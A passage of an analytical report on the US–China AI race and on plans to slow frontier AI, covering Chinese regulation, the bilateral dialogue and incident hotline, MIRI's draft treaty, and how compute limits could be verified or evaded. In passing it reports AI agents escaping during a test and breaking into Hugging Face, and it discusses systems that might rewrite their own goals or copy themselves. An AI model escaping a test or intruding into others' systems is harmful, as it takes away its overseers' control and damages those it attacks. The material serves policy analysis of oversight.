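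Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that anyone would stay ahead for long. It points out that the most popular model on Cursor, a tool for programmers, changed nearly every month in 2025. That shows close competition between companies in an ordinary year, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if one of them fully automated its research first.

A secret project would be harder to respond to. Small Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot have to keep releasing models to raise money, according to Mint, so they can't easily work in secret, but a state laboratory or a company with other income could. A secret project would need many chips, and taking them from public projects would delay Chinese releases. Outsiders looking only at public models would then think China was falling further behind. No source suggests that this explains the delays of late 2026,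 but it means that a growing lag in public models can't by itself prove that a slowdown is safe.

A slowdown may also be hard to reverse. The Brussels Times calls one confined to American companies "a unilateral handicap" and notes how much they rely on borrowed money. The largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026, and investors already charged more to hold AI-related debt than other investment-grade debt. If slower progress reduced expected revenue, these companies might build fewer data centres. The compute advantage that Parrack relies on would then shrink, and lifting the cap wouldn't restore it for years. A cap on research alone would carry less of this risk than a general limit on compute, because companies could use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

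Fist and colleagues do not want any rule to systematically disadvantage the more cautious countries. They also worry that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would give up the American advantage in compute without specifically slowing the riskiest research.

Lifland would have the United States pause research before any treaty, partly to show China that it was serious. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If China didn't slow in response, a seven-month pause would use up a seven-month lead, so the United States would have to reach an agreement or restart well before then.

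## What China wants, and the talks with Washington

Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards depends on what China's leaders want from AI. American officials usually assume those leaders want to build superintelligence first. Official Chinese plans, however, mostly aim to spread AI through the economy, though the heads of some leading Chinese companies talk like their American rivals. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI risks regularly, but by early December it was unclear whether the next exchange, due in November, had taken place.

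### Is China racing for the same thing?

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its main AI policy, "AI Plus", which promotes the use of AI in fields such as scientific research, industry, consumer products and public administration. The government wants adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants better basic models, but the policy sets no target for general intelligence or superintelligence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had likewise told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI development should be oriented towards applications.

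A government with these aims would lose less if frontier AI slowed down than one that expected the first superintelligence to determine the outcome of the whole competition. A factory or hospital usually needs a cheap, reliable model more than the best one.

Some official statements are more ambitious. In 2017 the State Council said that China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first reading would mean that the party had adopted the same goal as OpenAI and DeepSeek, while the second would mean only that it was paying attention to systems like ChatGPT. The phrase is therefore poor evidence on its own that the state is racing to build superintelligence.

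The companies are less ambiguous about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk that the company's goal was general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence. Such statements also help companies attract researchers and investors, as they do in California, but DeepSeek has acted consistently with its stated goal, putting research ahead of building a large consumer business.

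The chip shortage makes the government's motives harder to judge, because a government whose companies can't get enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to stress applications, whatever it would do with more chips. AI Plus may reflect China's limited chip supply as well as its preferences, and the emphasis could change if Huawei's chips improved. A state project that gathered the country's best chips for one very large training run would be better evidence of a national race, but there is no public evidence of such a project. The evidence so far is consistent with a government that wants to be strong in AI generally, and several Chinese companies with larger ambitions.

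### What Chinese law controls

China has regulated AI services earlier and more firmly than the United States. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

To prepare for registration, a company tests its model against a technical standard that lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, and a model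 could pass without anyone checking whether it can break out of a sandbox.

| Chinese rule or document | In force or published | What it covers | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Services offered to the public | Yes |
| Measures on labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A wide range of risks, including loss of control | No |
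| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | AI that imitates a person and forms emotional ties with users | Yes |
| General AI law | Not yet passed | Undecided | Not yet |

The labelling measures require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data that software can read. The rules on human-like services took effect on July 15, 2026. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that providers remind users that they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user talks of suicide.

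Only the framework deals directly with the dangers that Amodei describes. Drafted by members of China's national cybersecurity standards committee, it warns that AI could escape human control and that it could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese officials have clearly thought about these risks, but the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

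The 2023 measures also exempt research on models that aren't offered to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally to build the next one without registering it. Data-protection and hacking laws still apply, but none of the rules above caps training compute or requires testing for dangerous abilities before internal use. The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market, which the White House can't do under its voluntary review. Neither government has a law that would stop a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

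That may change. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

### What Chinese companies publish about severe risks

Chinese companies have promised tests for severe risks more often than they have published results. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments covering red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and research on frontier safety. Neither set of commitments is legally binding.

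In September 2025, DeepSeek published one of the fuller company accounts of safety testing in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. The company rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and better with an external filter. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. The tests also mostly covered harmful answers, whereas the incidents of 2026 came from agents taking harmful actions.

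The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. They set "yellow lines", where a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines", which it should not cross. They tested recent Chinese and American models for risks in cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception, self-replication and automated AI research, and found that the models had crossed some yellow lines but no red ones. China therefore has people who can do such tests, but this doesn't show that companies run them before they use a new model.

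In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D for safety and Alibaba a D minus. Meta and xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C plus. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good internal practice would score badly. They are also a year old. Still, outsiders have little published evidence for judging whether a Chinese developer could slow down less than an American one and still be safe.

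### Beijing's answer to the pacing debate

American critics say pacing would help China, while Chinese critics say its purpose is to hold China back. The Chinese criticism appears in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main publisher. Chinese experts told the newspaper that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who doesn't, both want to preserve American dominance.

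Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would really slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke more generally, condemning fearmongering and "vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development.

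In his essay, Amodei asks for tighter chip controls and a larger American lead, which gives the charge of containment a solid basis. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow China more than the United States. But containment doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees of the frontier companies signed a statement asking for an international effort. Ma's prediction also looks worse now that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, though outsiders can't tell how much the delay set the company back.

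Xi and Trump both dismissed the idea of a slowdown before their September meeting, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), even though Altman suggested that an AI safety deal could win them the Nobel Peace Prize.

The debate in China continued after the second round of American essays on November 30. A few days later, Gao Wen said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He opposed holding back progress over any single worry, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

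Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the forum that evidence and markets should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reports. Gong and Gao reject a general slowdown, but some of their proposals resemble parts of Amodei's legislation.

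Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the discussion, thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He also warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. This is a problem for Gao's restriction as well as OpenAI's ceiling, because someone would have to recognise that a system could rewrite its goals before it did so.

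### Chinese researchers who want firmer limits

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than anyone did in Hong Kong. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 pause letter. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing, and together they proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

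That red line is close to the limit on full recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later. It is stricter in that it would require approval for each improvement, not only human involvement somewhere in the process. In July 2025, Yao joined another statement in Shanghai, which asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

These researchers are prominent, and some advise officials, but none can commit the government. Their support shows that restraint isn't purely an American idea. If Chinese leaders want to adopt a limit, they could cite these researchers and avoid appearing to accept Anthropic's.

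### What China proposes to other countries

Beijing prefers AI rules that many countries write together. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI.

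These proposals put as much weight on access as on safety. Under them, poorer countries would get AI, training and a say in the rules. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), *Global Times* presented the release of Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as part of China's contribution to governance.

Free model weights benefit the many countries that can't build a frontier model, but they also make China's position hard to combine with pacing. A rule that kept models private until they passed severe-risk tests would restrict the releases that Beijing describes as sharing, and it would affect Chinese developers most. American negotiators who proposed it would have to expect accusations of designing it to favor their own companies.

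### From Geneva to the September summit

In November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Xi and President Biden agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was specific, but it did not affect how either country developed AI.

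Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Their May summit in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, and the AI agreement grew out of trade talks and followed in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI exchange, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November and work on an emergency hotline, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The two sides hoped to agree on risks that included runaway agents.

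Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi approved a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments' accounts were similar in substance but named the dialogue differently. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text used the ordinary word for AI.

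The difference in names matters little by itself, but an agreement about "superintelligence" could cover far fewer systems than one about AI. The incident channel is meant for systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were not superintelligent in the usual sense.

### What counts as an incident

If a swarm of American AI agents escaped during a test and got into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an event wasn't a deliberate attack. A hotline could help if the American developer had noticed the escape, told its government, and given it enough evidence to convince Chinese officials.

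All of that requires rules which the September agreement didn't contain. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Chinese negotiators said they had run out of time in September and left the details for November, according to 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It gave three subjects for the November exchange:

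- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

The second subject is the most practical. Even New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would be too long here, because a government that thinks it is under attack may have to decide how to respond within hours.

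Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind SB 813, who said that his state could try cooperating with China before Washington was ready. California has incident reports to share but no authority over the military and intelligence matters that make an incident dangerous.

### Did the November exchange take place?

By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced a result. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave November 27 as the date of the talks and said both governments had confirmed it. No other report supports that date. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue only as planned for November.

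In December *The Free Press Journal*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI during the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Lower-ranking officials may have met without publicity, but if so, they have not said what they agreed on.

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, in a meeting that lasted about an hour. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed never to let AI take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions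 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The difference is large, since a commander who approved only the operation might have no part in choosing its targets.

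If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But it restricts how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply with it while developing stronger models as fast as they liked.

### What stands in the way

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department published its rule on rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury was therefore restricting China's access to compute while its secretary, Bessent, led the American side of the AI dialogue.

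Washington regards these as separate matters, and Bessent says that keeping the technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing has had the same complaint since Geneva. As long as the controls remained, a limit on frontier training would require the United States to give up part of its advantage and China to agree to stay behind. An American offer to ease the controls might make a limit more attractive, but it would reduce the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety and would be hard to reverse if China later broke its promise.

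Each government has recent reasons to distrust the other. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and when Trump and Xi met, Nvidia had just lost its chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese agent. Chinese commentators see talk of AI safety as another trade weapon. With this much mistrust, either government can mistake a defensive measure for preparation for an attack.

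Running the AI talks through the trade channel gives them the attention of two powerful officials who already know each other, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Neither Trump nor Xi has named a level of capability, an amount of compute or a degree of automated research at which he would stop. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint, which cited Fox News. At the same summit he described AI as "almost completely good", and he has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Xi wants the United Nations to lead. They therefore disagree about both who should write the rules and what the rules should say.

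Neither Trump nor Xi has much reason to be the first to propose a limit. If Trump named one, Beijing would learn how much he was willing to give up, and his critics at home would call it surrender. If Xi named one, he would be accepting a slowdown that his own officials had just described as fearmongering. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which suggests the talks might become harder if China caught up.

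The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The incident channel is the easiest item for them to finish there, since it would not require either country to slow down. Gong Ke suggested in Hong Kong that the two governments begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

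## An international agreement and how it could be checked

Neither the United States nor China is likely to limit its AI development for long unless it can tell whether the other is cheating. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty in the third step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments. The most detailed proposals for an agreement come from researchers outside government. The proposals differ on how much development to stop, but most rely on controlling chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them.

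### MIRI's draft treaty

Proposals for a worldwide moratorium go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). One of the fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft limits the number of operations in each training run:

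- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Models that already exist may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models that were already common in 2025. California's threshold for safety reports, 10²⁶ FLOP, is a hundred times higher than the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for a ban on large training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

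Under MIRI's draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Each country would have 120 days to gather these chips and hand over a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, and would then update the register every 90 days. The draft also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

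An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Any member country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but other countries still wouldn't know what was at the site.

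The draft treaty's first response to violations is sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it permits sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. A country could leave after 12 months' notice but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

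### Plan A: slow down instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project also wants to prevent dangerous systems until people know how to build them safely, but it would let AI development continue slowly under an agreement. Its *AI 2040* presents the group's proposed deal, Plan A, as a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay. Lifland, a member of the group, wants the United States to pause, negotiate and resume only if the talks fail. He considers both Plan A and MIRI's draft worth seeking.

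Semafor's *View* reports that the plan would stop frontier development for a couple of years. Companies in several countries would then build stronger models slowly, under what the plan calls a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

MIRI's draft agreement would ban much AI research, so that the compute needed for a dangerous model doesn't fall. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make all AI research public, which would let dozens of companies catch up and make it harder for one of them to hide a breakthrough. But published methods would also help anyone with a secret cluster, so Plan A depends more than MIRI's draft on finding hidden chips and less on policing researchers.

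Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The comparison fairly describes the politics of 2026, when the American and Chinese governments had barely agreed to talk about incidents.

### Smaller agreements

Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching a treaty in stages. The United States and China might first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They could then confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centres are and what their most consequential systems can do. They could also give each other notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after both countries had tested ways of checking them.

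These smaller promises vary in how easily a rival could check them. A country can compare a rival's list of large data centres with its own satellite pictures. It can check a promise about cyberattacks only after an attack, and then it has to work out who was responsible. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November would be harder still to check, since counting chips doesn't show whether an officer approved a strike.

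Governments have accepted partial agreements before. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A similar AI agreement might cover training runs too large to hide and exempt smaller ones.

### Finding and counting the chips

An inspector first has to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public information.

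Governments could learn much more by demanding sales records, requiring owners to report their clusters and inspecting buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remaining 4.5 million chips could also be traced, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so some of the missing chips are probably there.

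New chips are easier to count than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement, which could serve as a model. China's own chip factories would need inspectors too, especially as Huawei's production grows.

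Governments already have satellites and export records, but an international register of chips and continuous inspection of chip factories are only proposals. The Chip Security Act, which was in the American defence bill in December 2026, could provide part of such a register, covering chips the United States exports.

### Working out what a cluster did

The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors also need to know how each cluster has been used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed. The table combines its assessment with work from 2026.

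| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Basic versions exist; versions that resist a government need development | Owners or manufacturers could tamper with them |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development; the strongest designs are only proposals | May require redesigned hardware |
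| Power sensors and reruns | Check samples of declared work and account for the rest | Early laboratory tests; needs development | Operators may disguise training |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report cheating | Could start now; asylum under a treaty is only a proposal | Loyal or frightened staff stay silent |
| Interviews | Find inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start now | Staff may lie well |
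| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Exists | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. Combining layers works best when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and their failures are independent, the project has a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. But a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human spying at once.

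Power sensors combined with reruns show how the technical layers might work:

1. The operator declares each job and records hashes of its programs, data and results, so that it can't change them later.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the job at random.
3. They repeat those parts on a small cluster that both countries have secured, and compare the results.
4. They use power readings to estimate how much work the whole data centre did, and check that the declared jobs account for it.

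If the operator has falsified 5% of the parts, 60 random checks will find at least one false part about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This assumes that a false part always fails the check. According to Baker and colleagues, programs and data designed to fool reruns are an unsolved problem.

Small errors in the power accounting could also matter a lot. If inspectors can't explain 5% of the work at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5,000 chips might be doing something else. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days but would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁶, so a higher limit is much easier to check.

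Power readings can reveal the type of work chips are doing as well as the amount. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables told training from other work with 97% accuracy. The paper's own test found that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm for a whole data centre, and that hiding it would be expensive. However, the test used a model of a data centre and its meter, and the method also mistakes other work with a similar rhythm for training.

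*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real chip, an Nvidia H200, but not from a full data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested whether operators can fool the programs that classify AI work. These programs also become less accurate when an operator divides training among several providers.

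Checking that nobody is training a new model is also easier than checking what an existing one is doing. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do much of the research, an agreement would also have to control how models are used, which would require more invasive monitoring. By late 2026, METR estimated that AI had already helped double Anthropic's pace. An international version of Amodei's waiting period would therefore require checking how existing models are used, which is the least developed part of verification.

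### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Inspectors who can see everything in a data centre could steal the model, and might also see military plans or customers' private data. MIRI's draft would let them examine training code and data under supervision but not remove storage devices, and would log what they looked at. Military sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks.

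Each country also has to trust the monitoring equipment. The Americans would worry that a Chinese-built device in an American data centre was sending secrets to Beijing, while China would worry that an American-built one reported false results. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both sides examine in advance, and small, secure computing clusters that analyse the data and reveal only whether the operator has complied.

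*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare this evidence with the operator's claims. The method doesn't help to find undeclared clusters.

A power meter outside the building protects secrets better than a network tap but reveals less. Until the more revealing devices are secure, a treaty would have to rely heavily on people inside data centres, or require countries to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't monitor adequately.

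### Could a country hide a cluster?

The time a cluster needs to reach a training limit is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*),

where *C* is the limit in FLOP, *N* the number of chips and *r* the useful operations each performs per second. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works at half its maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A single chip would then need about 11,700 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

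The table applies this to four clusters. The power figures use the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The last column combines the judgements of Koopmanschap and Barten with those of Scher and colleagues.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
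| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 0.13 MW | Poor; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 1.3 MW | Uncertain; its cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 13 MW | Good, unless someone hides it deliberately |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 130 MW | Very good; hard to hide, but not impossible |

The evidence for the boundary near 10,000 chips is thin and comes mainly from one program that detects data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since they have sharper images and other sources.

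A country could also hide a large cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100s could work underwater, but repairing them during a long training run would be extremely difficult. Repairs would be easier in a mine, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building, where nobody would notice deliveries or workers arriving. The building would still need power, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could power a large cluster without the public grid.

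The lower the compute limit, the smaller the clusters inspectors must be able to find. Someone breaking the agreement could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year with about 32 H100s, 10²⁶ with 3,200 and 10²⁷ with 32,000. Satellites have a good chance of finding only the largest of these clusters. Enforcing MIRI's much lower limit depends on tracing almost every small cluster through sales records and informers.

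Breaking MIRI's limit once would not necessarily be dangerous, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would resemble a good model of 2025. With the methods of 2026, a cheater who wanted a frontier model would probably need at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10,000 H100s running for four months, which inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding.

But they must find the cluster before it starts work, because 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in little more than a day. Under MIRI's dispute procedure, a government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and a further 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council approves an inspection.

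### Where the agreement could fail

The calculations above assume today's training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10,000 H100s would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The cluster needed would shrink from one that satellites could find to one roughly the size of a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden clusters is likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail as training needs less compute.

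MIRI's draft includes two measures meant to prevent this. The head of its technical body could immediately lower the training limits for up to 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep them lower. The draft also bans research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred may be essential, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

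But useful research doesn't always require a large company. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a completely different kind of AI. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to watch. Banning them from publishing their ideas would also raise free speech questions. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

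A cheater could also split a training run among many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s have slightly more computing power than a single cluster of 1,000, and a group of 16 that worked alone would not have to be in a declared building. MIRI's draft forbids linking such groups, but inspectors would have to detect the links. Training usually moves far more data between chips than running a finished model for customers does, so slow connections between sites can limit it. Methods for training over slow connections would remove that limit, so the draft also bans research on them.

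No treaty can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. MIRI's draft therefore lets people keep using those models but limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. The 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring would reach this limit in about 73 days. The draft also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, which makes the largest models harder to train on them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in 16 H100s, but smaller open models would fit easily.

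### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Scher and colleagues borrow much of their draft from older treaties. The 1991 START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to declare their strategic weapons and accept inspections. The idea of challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and similar equipment could show that switched-off chips stayed off. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, much as an AI agreement could cap FLOP.

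Advanced chips, like nuclear material, are also hard to make and come from few places. This is probably the most useful similarity, because a country that can't obtain chips in secret can't build a large secret cluster.

Several differences make AI harder to control:

- Ordinary businesses use AI chips every day, whereas few civilians need enriched uranium. Inspectors have to distinguish legal from illegal uses of the same machine.
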